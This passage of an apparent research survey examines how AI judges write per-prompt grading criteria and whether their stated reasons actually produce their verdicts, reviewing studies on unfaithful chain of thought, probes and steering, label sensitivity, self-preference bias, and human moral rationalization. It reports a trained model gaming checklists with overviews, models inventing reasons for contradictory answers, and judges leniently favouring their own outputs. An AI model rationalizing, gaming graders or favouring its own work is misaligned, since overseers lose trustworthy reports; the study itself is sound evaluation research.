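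*OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* start the same way but produce separate criteria for each prompt. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the prompt, the chosen and rejected answers, and the labels, and asks it for "hard rules" (explicit requirements in the prompt) and "principles" (general qualities such as sound reasoning). It then trains a smaller model to write such criteria from the prompt alone, so the smaller model sees no answers when it is used.

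In *CDRRM*, a judge first selects the aspects of quality that matter for the request, assesses each answer on them, and quotes the passages that support its assessment. A larger model then writes a short set of criteria that best explains the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. The paper calls the differences it finds "causal". The quotations ensure that a difference exists in the text, which helps prevent invented criteria. But two answers of any length differ in dozens of ways, and finding a difference doesn't show that it influenced the person's choice. To show that, the team would have to edit the difference out of the chosen answer and ask people to choose again. Unlike OpenRubrics, CDRRM trains its criteria writer to read both answers as well as the prompt.

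### The filter that keeps criteria which reproduce the label

OpenRubrics and CDRRM both check the criteria before training on them. A judge J receives the prompt, the two answers and the criteria R, and the developers keep R only if

J(x, y₁, y₂, R) = ℓ.

In OpenRubrics, the same model writes the criteria and judges the answers. When there are more than two answers, the criteria must give the right result in at least half of the pairwise comparisons, and only the correctly judged pairs go into the training data.

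Passing shows that this judge returns the labelled verdict on this pair when the criteria R are in its instructions, but the judge might have returned the same verdict without them. Suppose that a judge picks the labelled answer 75% of the time unaided. Criteria that have no effect on it will then pass 75% of the time. If criteria that do guide it pass 95% of the time, passing raises the odds that the criteria had any influence by a factor of only 95/75, or about 1.3. A second run without the criteria would be more informative, because it would identify the pairs on which they change the verdict.

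Repeated attempts weaken the filter further. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to generated images. If a rubric fails to recover the label, a model rewrites it and tries again, up to a set limit. If the judge picks the labelled image in a pair 60% of the time whatever the rubric, and the attempts are independent, some version will pass within three attempts about 94% of the time. The paper calls the check "a weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors", which seems right.

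Passing the filter also doesn't show that the criteria state why the annotator preferred an answer, because several principles can fit one verdict. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. An annotator prefers a brief answer that recommends blotting with cold water to a long, cheerful one that recommends scrubbing, because scrubbing would damage the rug. Criteria based on brevity, a plain tone or protecting the material would all reproduce the label, so the filter keeps all three.

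The same three criteria would conflict on another pair. If a brief answer recommends hot water and a long one recommends blotting, the criterion about brevity favours the answer that would ruin the rug. A filter that tests each set of criteria only on the pair it came from won't detect this conflict. Inverse Constitutional AI does test principles on other comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* in effect does too, because it merges the surviving criteria into one rubric for a whole task and then measures the judge's agreement with people on four benchmarks. Agreement rose by 1.7 to 6.3 points. By that stage, however, the criteria are a fixed list that applies to every prompt, much like a constitution.

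Finally, the label may not identify the better answer. Liu and colleagues give an example that they count as a failure of DeepSeek-GRM. A user complains that an assistant's "real time" cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One answer admits that it has no access to current prices and explains where to find them. The other apologizes and lists "updated" prices, with no sign that it looked them up. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first answer by 7 to 5, but the second is labelled as better. A filter based on that label would have discarded DeepSeek-GRM's criteria and kept any that led a judge to prefer the new list of prices. In OpenRubrics, the labels for science and medical questions come from two existing reward models rather than from people, so the criteria that pass the filter are those that lead a judge to the same preferences as those models.

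An experiment in *CDRRM* raises a different doubt, about how much the reward model uses the criteria. Most items in existing collections had at least seven criteria. *CDRRM* deleted one to three of them at random, along with their explanations, and retrained the reward model. Validation accuracy, originally 95.65%, never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. *CDRRM* concludes that many criteria are redundant, but the result would be equally expected if the reward model made little use of the criteria and judged the answers directly. Deleting all the criteria, or replacing them with criteria from unrelated prompts, would help decide between these interpretations.

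### Criteria that change with the answer

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) regard criteria that depend on the answer as an advantage. In *CriticGen*, a model writes a separate rubric for each answer to a question, mostly on mathematical and other reasoning problems. The rubric has about eight dimensions, such as clarity or numerical correctness, each scored from 0 to 5. A second model then scores the answer on each dimension, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer.

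To find out how much the rubrics vary, they took 180 questions with three to five answers each and collected the words in the names of the dimensions. For two rubrics with word sets A and B, they computed

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. Rubrics for different answers to the same question differed by 0.37 on average. As a control, they generated rubrics twice from the question alone, and these differed by only 0.09. If each rubric used 20 different words in its names, a shift of 0.09 would mean that two rubrics shared about 19 of them, and a shift of 0.37 about 15.

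A control of this kind is essential because models vary their wording even when nothing has changed, but the closest control would compare two rubrics for the same question and the same answer. A model that reads an answer as well as a question may vary more from run to run, even if the answer stays the same. The measure also counts "numerical correctness" and "arithmetic accuracy" as entirely different. It would miss a change in what earns a 5, because Du and colleagues left out the text of the scales to limit the effect of paraphrase. The answer probably does influence which qualities the model assesses, but we can't tell from the figure of 0.37 how strongly, or whether any of the rubrics conflict.

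They defend this sensitivity on the grounds that general criteria may miss the particular omission, contradiction or broken constraint in an answer, so nobody learns how to fix it. They had raters compare CriticGen's rubrics with a fixed list of nine dimensions on 240 question-answer pairs, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, CriticGen's rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance against the list's 3.33, and 4.24 for coverage against 4.03. GPT-5 also graded both versions of each answer under the same rubric item, and by its grades one version of CriticGen improved 73% of answers and made under 7% worse.

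The case for showing the writer the answer is persuasive for feedback, since a teacher who has read an essay can write more useful comments than one who has read only the assignment. But when each answer gets its own rubric, the scores are on different scales and can't be compared to rank the answers. A correct solution that skips steps might get a demanding rubric about completeness, while a wrong solution with every step written out gets an easy one about clarity and scores higher. The raters' verdict doesn't settle this, because they judged relevance by how well a rubric fitted the question and the answer, and a rubric that a model had tailored to excuse an answer could also have scored well. The comparison with the fixed list also doesn't show how much a rubric written from the question alone would have gained, because the fixed list depends on neither the question nor the answer.

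### Checklists written with and without the answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. A large model wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions, either from the user's request alone or after reading answers of varying quality from four smaller models. In the second case, it had to list all the ways an answer might fail, without being told which answer people preferred.

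The researchers assessed the checklists for 50 requests by hand, and GPT-4o assessed those for all 500 requests in the collection.

| Quality of the checklist | By hand, request only | By hand, with answers | GPT-4o, request only | GPT-4o, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the better list (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Follows naturally from the request | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
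| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One point per question | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

Checklists written with sight of the answers did better in both assessments and also worked better in training. The paper describes the two assessments as consistent in direction, but comprehensiveness rose by 8 points in one and fell by more than 4 in the other, so it's unclear whether reading answers helps a model think of more requirements. In both assessments, the criteria also followed a little less naturally from the request. This small drop is what one would expect if the model sometimes turned an accidental feature of an answer into a requirement.

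This design avoids the main danger in DeepSeek-GRM's by letting the writer of the principles learn from answers without seeing the ones to be graded. The large model writes a checklist from one set of answers, and the team then samples two new answers from the model in training to grade with it. The checklist can still overemphasize the typical mistakes of small models, but it can't be written to favour one of the two graded answers, because neither existed yet.

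In early runs, though, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and these overviews scored well on the checklists. The team then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. Sun and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in 2023 by adding three hand-picked instructions. Both fixes added a small constitution to the more specific criteria.

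### What higher accuracy can show about rationalization

As with SPRI, good results alone can't show whether the principles produced the verdicts. Accuracy is more informative when only the principles change. DeepSeek-GRM lost 2.4 points without principles, which suggests that writing them makes some difference. It doesn't show that their content matters, because the model also had less text in which to examine the answers before scoring them. A fairer comparison would give the model equally long but irrelevant principles. The difference was larger in the checklist experiments. Training with checklists raised a model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1, while training with the same judge and no checklist lowered it to 76.1. But the checklists weren't the only change, because the method that used them also used small programs to check requirements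 such as the presence of a keyword.

Average accuracy can also hide most of the influence that principles have. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9% when it wrote its own principles. On 1,000 items, that drop would result if the principles made two correct verdicts wrong, or if they changed 202 verdicts, about a fifth of the total, by correcting 100 and spoiling 102. The difference in accuracy gives only the minimum number of verdicts that changed, so a developer has to compare the verdicts item by item to measure the principles' influence.

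Even if many verdicts changed, one kind of rationalization would go undetected. If a model favours an answer and then writes a principle to justify it, that principle may well sway any judge that reads it afterwards, as DeepSeek-GRM's principles swayed GPT-4o. To find out whether the principle caused or rationalized the first model's own verdict, researchers would have to change what that model believes or prefers before it writes, and then check whether its stated reasons change too.

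## Do models' stated reasons produce their verdicts?

People use "rationalization" to describe three things that don't always occur together. A judge may settle on its verdict before it writes an explanation. Its stated reason may have no effect, so that deleting it would leave the verdict unchanged. Or the reason may mislead because it leaves out what produced the verdict, such as the order of the answers. Someone can see immediately that 4,386 is even and still give the true reason afterwards. A misleading reason can also affect the verdict. If a judge that favours long answers cites thoroughness, writing that reason may push it further towards them.

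When a model writes its own principles, deciding before it writes them does little harm if the principle states the actual basis for the decision. But a developer can't use a principle to steer the model if it has no effect on the verdict, and an auditor who relies on a misleading principle will check the wrong standard.

Most experiments on this subject study a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call such reasoning post-hoc if the model did not need it at all to reach its answer. They compare p, the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, with q, the probability of the same answer when an instruction tells the model not to reason:

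N = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

When p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, N is 0.88, so the reasoning mattered a great deal. When q is 0.88, N is only 0.10. But N exaggerates changes near certainty. A drop from 0.99 to 0.9 gives 0.83, although the model would rarely change its answer. Another measure from the same paper replaces the reasoning with an equally long passage about a different problem. DeepSeek-GRM's comparison with and without principles lacks this control.

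Both tests would work on principles without modification. An experimenter would delete the principle, or swap in one written for an unrelated prompt, and measure how far the probability of the verdict falls. That would show whether the principle affects the verdict, but not whether it is misleading.

### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

Experimenters can expose misleading reasons without looking inside a model by asking two questions whose answers must differ. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built 4,834 such pairs from facts about places, films, books and other subjects. A pair might be "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning before saying yes or no.

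One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 runs, pointing out in one that they lie in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it said no in 126 of 200 runs, arguing in one that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense. Each argument looks reasonable alone. But if the model had compared hemispheres in the second question too, its answer would have been yes. Applying the continent argument to the first question would still have given no.

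Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair against a model only if its accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. The model must also lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, and it must be less accurate on the question whose correct answer goes against that lean. The table gives the share of pairs that met these conditions.

| Model | Contradictory pairs (%) |
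|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training as an assistant | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.04 |

The last three models reason at length before they answer, and they contradicted themselves least. General ability doesn't explain all the differences, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking contradicted itself four times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at similar accuracy. More reasoning didn't always help. When the team raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words), it contradicted itself slightly more often. With the higher limit, it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined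 for lack of information.

The lowest rates may be a little too high. When the eight most consistent models gave 100 responses per question instead of ten, an average of 76% of their contradictory pairs still met the conditions.

Arcuschin and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls. If it recalls 1994 as a film's release date in one question and 1997 in the other, each answer may follow from the date it recalled. The model would be inconsistent, but its reasons would have produced its answers. But they report that models often kept their facts steady for one question and altered them for the other. They also found that a model's internal activity partly revealed whether it leaned towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

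The case for rationalization is strongest where the argument changes but the facts stay the same, as with the river and the salt flat. But altered facts were among the most common patterns, and faulty recall explains them at least as well as rationalization does. The rates in the table therefore measure inconsistency, some unknown part of which is rationalization. The method also misses any rationalization that leads to consistent answers.

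For the contradictory pairs, the experiment gives good evidence that some of the stated reasons were misleading and weaker evidence that the model had settled on its answer early. It can't show whether the reasons had an effect, because the team never edited them. A model that writes principles could easily do what Gemini did with "south" and adopt whatever standard suits its answer. The very low rates for reasoning models offer little reassurance about written principles, because developers train those models heavily on questions with checkable answers, like these comparisons but unlike the question of how blunt to be with a grieving user.

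### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines the internal workings of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

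The team recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before its reasoning began. They averaged these over 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

On 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed along w. This kind of formula, which estimates a property from a model's internal activity, is called a probe. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the individual figures.

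| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Social acts | 0.996 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Logic | 0.748 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

The probe predicted answers least well on logic, where reasoning improved accuracy most, so these models seem to work out at least some answers as they write. In judging social acts, the task most like applying a principle about good answers, the probe predicted the verdict almost perfectly, and reasoning did not change average accuracy.

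A good prediction doesn't by itself show that the model had decided. If a question describes someone insulting a stranger, any reader can guess the verdict, and the probe may have picked up the insult rather than a decision about it. Cox and colleagues therefore added a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token while it wrote its reasoning, to push it towards the opposite answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. Pushing along w flipped more answers than the random push in every case, and the difference was greatest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models. The random push also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if it had reduced the model to guessing.

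GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers. Sometimes the tested model invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Sometimes it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so the stated reasons clearly didn't produce the answer. The invented facts are harder to interpret, because the push may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence may then have led it to the answer. Since the push continued through the whole response, the experiment can't separate its effect on the reasoning from its effect on the answer. It would help to give the invented text to an unmodified copy of the model and see how that copy answers.

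Two further tests show that a model can settle on an answer early and still respond to the reasoning it reads. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with flawed reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted the original answers nearly perfectly.

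A principle can therefore still change a model's verdict when the model has an early leaning. A principle from a constitution can do this because someone else wrote it. But if the model writes the principle itself, the same leaning may shape the principle, which would then support the verdict the model already favored. This could explain why an irrelevant principle from outside had a large effect in Zhan and colleagues' test of SPRI, while GPT-4o's own principles hardly changed its accuracy.

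The same method would apply directly to principles that models write for each prompt. An experimenter could train a probe on the model's activations just before it writes its principle, check whether the probe predicts the verdict, and then steer the model toward the opposite verdict to see if the principle changes to match. It is uncertain how strong the result would be in a current model, because when Cox and colleagues also tried steering a reasoning model, steering in either direction changed few of its answers.

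### Reasoning written backwards from a given answer

Some developers show a model a question with its answer and ask for the reasoning that connects them, because they have many good answers but few records of how anyone reached them. The answer comes first, as in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted samples, so the reasoning can't affect it. The reasoning isn't necessarily misleading, though, since a proof can be valid even if its author already knew the result.

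Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, worry about what such reasoning teaches. The model that learns from it will have to reason without the answer. They measure the reasoning's dependence on the answer in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring is the average, over all tokens of the reasoning, of

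H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A large difference means that seeing the answer narrows the choice of words at each step.

High probabilistic anchoring is ambiguous, because sound reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring is the most useful of the three for studying principles. An experimenter could compute it for principles written by a model that reads the preference label, and compare the model's uncertainty with and without that label.

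When a model was told in strong terms not to reveal the answer until the end, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.5 on a rescaled index, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.7. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more after being told not to, though they did not observe any such process in the model. A simpler possible explanation is that a model has to use the answer to know which words to avoid. Either way, a developer who shows a model the preference label and asks it to ignore the label when writing principles might make the principles depend more on the label and make that dependence harder to see.

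Their remedy is to have the model first write a skeleton, which is a list of abstract steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out specific values ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3, and both other measures also fell. The model still sees the answer at both stages, so the skeleton reduces its dependence on the answer but can't remove it.

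The benefits also appeared in training. The team trained Qwen3-8B on each kind of reasoning and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. The model scored 50.8 after training with ordinary backwards reasoning, 52.8 with the strongly worded instruction and 56.3 with skeletons. Skeletons from a specially trained teacher model raised the score to 59.5.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the results were much worse. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 before this training, 33.3 after training on ordinary backwards reasoning, and 44.2 with the best skeletons. Peng and colleagues blame reasoning written with the answer already known, but they also say that the training data contained little comparable mathematics. They didn't train a version on forward reasoning over the same questions, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. They did make that comparison with a smaller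 set of 16,000 questions, and on ArenaHard forward reasoning scored 45.2 and ordinary backwards reasoning 44.0. This small difference fits DeepSeek's finding that hinted samples were useful but less so than the others.

### Judges that see a label on each answer

If a judge's reasons produce its verdicts, an irrelevant label should change neither. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by having five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries of the same document. The judges saw either no labels, true labels, false labels or placebo badges. The true labels said whether a language model or an older summarising program had written each text, the false labels swapped the two, and the placebo badges sounded credible but meant nothing. Most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model, so quality had little to do with any preference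 between them, but this also meant that the "true" labels in those experiments were not really true.

Each judge worked under three prompting schemes. In the direct scheme, it gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criteria scheme, it was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the locked-notes scheme, it first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone.

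The main measure is the share of changes from the blind verdicts that went towards the answer the label favoured. In a fourth test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and counted changes towards that summary.

| Scheme | True labels | False labels | Placebo badges | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | About 0 | About 1.00 for three of five judges | 0.35–0.70 |
| Criteria | 0.91–1.00 | Near 0 to about 1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.90–0.97 |
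| Locked notes | 0.00–0.77 | Mostly near 0 | Near 0 to 0.63 | 0.00–0.18 |

These scores don't measure how many verdicts changed. A judge that changed one verdict in a thousand would score 1.00 if that change followed the label.

The direct scheme's results are also odd. If the judges were following labels, swapping the labels between two equivalent texts should have moved the verdicts about as far in the opposite direction, but it hardly moved them that way. The judges may have leaned towards the same text whenever they saw labels, regardless of which text had which label.

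The padding test is easier to interpret because Tapwal and colleagues also report the size of the effect. Padding moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary in the direct scheme, 9 to 14% in the criteria scheme, and at most 2% with locked notes. Naming criteria made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because a padded text looks more complete. The printed instruction for the criteria scheme puts the verdict before the explanation, so a judge that follows it writes its reasons too late for them to affect the verdict.

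Locked notes look better on almost every measure, but this is partly because judges that used them declared 82 to 94% of blind comparisons a tie, while direct judges almost never did. A tie is a sensible verdict on two paraphrases, but it also leaves fewer preferences for a label to reverse.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. When the verdict stayed the same under a label, the explanation still differed from the blind one by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, a difference that large would require the numerical representations of the two texts to point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the padding test, so the higher figures need checking. The study reports no confidence intervals.

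The results suggest that making a judge record its evidence before it reaches a verdict can reduce the influence of irrelevant cues. This applies only partly to principles that a model writes itself. The researchers chose the four criteria and kept them fixed, so the judges could not pick a criterion to suit the label, whereas a model that reads the label before writing its principles can write ones that suit it.

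### A judge that sees the opposite criterion

The study of reversed criteria by Bagaria and colleagues tests most directly whether a written standard affects a verdict. Its reversal rates were low (16.8% for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama), but all the models that produced them were small. Gemma and Llama have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the judge and Mistral, which wrote the reversed criteria, have about 7 billion each.

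The breakdown of the remaining cases makes those percentages look less alarming. The judge passed the same answer under both a criterion and its opposite in only 0.8% of Gemma's cases and 3.1% of Llama's. It failed the answer under both in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's. This could be because the answers never mention the criterion's subject, or because the judge fails nearly everything.

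The counts suggest a problem beyond silent answers. The judge's two verdicts would tend to match if it ignored the criterion and simply rated the answer, and they would tend to differ if it applied the criterion. But the first verdict hardly predicts the second. Gemma's answers were about as likely to fail the reversed criterion whether they had passed or failed the original. A mixture of silent answers and proper reversals could produce this pattern, and so could a judge whose verdicts had little to do with either text.

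A second experiment suggests that the judge is weak in general. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. A judge that can't reliably tell such answers apart will also miss a change of criterion, even if no earlier verdict influences it.

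These results support the claim that stated criteria can have little effect on a small judge's verdicts. They don't show that the judge had decided on its verdict early, and nobody examined whether its reasons were misleading. For principles written for each prompt, the results suggest only that a weak judge may make little use of them when grading.

A third finding is that a small classifier predicted the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of about 80% or more, where guessing would give 50%. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. This suggests that a model that writes its own criteria could make an answer likely to pass or fail by setting an easy or demanding standard, even if it applies that standard correctly.

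### Judges that grade their own answers

Larger judges follow criteria much better, but their verdicts can still depend on who wrote the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another's answers and their own. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. For every criterion an answer objectively failed, they recorded whether the judge wrongly passed it, and then computed

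ratio = (wrong passes on the judge's own failures) / (wrong passes on the failures of unrelated models)

with each term as a rate. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

On IFEval, a test of simple instructions like the one about commas, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, and the highest was 1.47. Pombal and colleagues count only two of these differences as statistically significant, so most could be chance. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.15.

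Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's errors might be harder to spot, since a strong programmer makes subtle mistakes. They sorted the answers into four groups by how many of the 12 judges' verdicts on each answer were correct. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the group with the clearest answers. This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out errors peculiar to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it in the same way when it grades the program. Its verdict would then be wrong and lenient, but its stated reasoning could still be what produced the verdict.

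The IFEval results show that an objective criterion doesn't fully determine a judge's verdict. An auditor who reads "criterion met" would not learn that the answer's origin had made that verdict more likely. The results don't show that the criteria had no effect, since judges got 81 to 91% of all verdicts right. They also can't show that the judges' reasons were misleading, because the judges gave verdicts without explanations.

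More reasoning did not remove the effect. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise because a judge makes fewer mistakes about other models' answers, even if it is no more lenient towards its own. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18.

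Newer models show a similar preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the average preference by only about 0.09 positions, so hiding names is a poor safeguard against it.

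Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model or the other judges were closer to the truth. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale. This could happen if Terra scores every answer strictly, and the instructions allowed the ranking to depart from the scores. But anyone who read only the scores on the five criteria would have wrongly concluded that Terra was harsh on its own answers.

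In a smaller test on 100 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and asked the same judges to rank the answers on overall quality. The judges' average preference for their own answers was 1.26 positions. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. The criteria evidently made little difference to which answers these judges preferred, though the rankings would be expected to agree often if the criteria described what the judges already valued.

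The same comparison would work for a model that writes its own principles if it also measured how often the judge reverses a preference under identical instructions. Judges don't always repeat their verdicts, and without that rate for these eight, it's impossible to tell how many of the remaining 8.5% of reversals the criteria caused.

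## What experiments on people show about the order of principle and verdict

Psychologists can change one detail of a case and see whether people then endorse a different principle, though they can't steer a person's brain activity the way Cox and colleagues steered a model's activations. If people switch principles even though they regard the detail as morally irrelevant, that suggests they fitted the principle to a verdict they already favoured.

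### Principles that change with the victim

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, used dilemmas in which killing a few innocent people saves many more. People who endorse the killing because it saves more lives are applying consequentialism, the view that its consequences determine whether an act is right. The opposing view is that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they do. In a preliminary survey of 238 students, 87% called a victim's race irrelevant to such decisions, and 87% said the same of nationality. Liberals' and conservatives' answers did not reliably differ.

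In Study 1a, a man throws a large stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people. Half of the participants read that the stranger was Tyrone Payton and that the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read about Chip Ellsworth III and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. In Study 1b, throwing a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat would save everyone else, and only the man's name varied. In Study 3, an attack in Iraq unintentionally kills civilians. The attackers were either American troops who killed Iraqi civilians or Iraqi insurgents who killed American civilians.

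Study 4 used the same attacks but was designed to change what people favoured through priming. Participants first unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words about patriotism ("flag", "loyal") or multiculturalism ("diversity", "minority").

| Study | People | Who shifted towards consequentialism, and when | Size of shift | Who did not reliably shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: trolley | 88 | Liberals, when the victim's name suggested he was White | 0.80 | More conservative participants (0.02) |
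| 1b: lifeboat | 176 | Liberals, when the victim's name suggested he was White | 0.38 | More conservative participants (0.10) |
| 3: attack in Iraq | 144 | Conservatives, when the victims were Iraqi | 0.70 | Liberals (0.32, in the other direction) |
| 4: attack, with priming | 92 | People primed with patriotism, when the victims were Iraqi | 0.58 | Either group, when the victims were American (0.33, in the other direction) |

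The shifts in the first three rows are twice the published regression coefficients, because the researchers coded the two versions of each case as −1 and 1. These shifts are estimates for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the sample's average. The 0.58 in Study 4 is the difference between 4.17 and 3.59 on a 7-point scale.

Few participants seemed aware of the influence. In Study 1b, 92% of those the researchers asked said they would have answered the same way if the victim had been of another race. Each political camp shifted in at least one study, so the results don't show that one side is more principled than the other.

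In every study, however, the researchers averaged people's verdicts on the case with their agreement with general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let a few innocents die for a greater good. The answers were correlated, so people's agreement with the principles probably shifted along with their verdicts, but the paper doesn't report the general statements separately. Study 1b, the cleanest test, found the smallest effect. Study 3 changed who attacked as well as who died, and a conservative might have thought that an army has a better claim to use force than insurgents do. In Study 4, the key statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05), and many priming effects of this kind have failed to replicate.

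### Consistent answers from the same person

In Study 2, 38 students judged both trolley cases, one after the other. Their answers hardly changed between the cases, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who started with Tyrone's case rejected consequentialism there and then in Chip's, while those who started with Chip's case were more accepting of it in both. Every student said that race should not count.

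Uhlmann and colleagues conclude that people believe their principles are general, even though the first case influenced which principle they adopted. The evidence for consistency is strong, but the evidence for the effect of the first case is weak because the published statistics appear to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as independent. Counting each student once would raise the p-value from 0.03 to roughly 0.13.

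The important result for per-prompt principles is the students' consistency. A student who had just judged Tyrone's case could remember the answer and repeat it for Chip. SPRI's base model writes principles for each prompt with no record of the others, so it is more like the participants in Studies 1a and 1b, who each saw only one case and couldn't notice a conflict.

### Setting the standard before meeting the applicants

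In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether people judge more fairly if they commit to a standard in advance. Each participant assessed one applicant for police chief, either a man or a woman, who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants who assessed a man decided that the job required whichever qualities he had, though they didn't rate those qualities more highly than others rated a woman's. DeepSeek-GRM could do something similar when it sets its weights.

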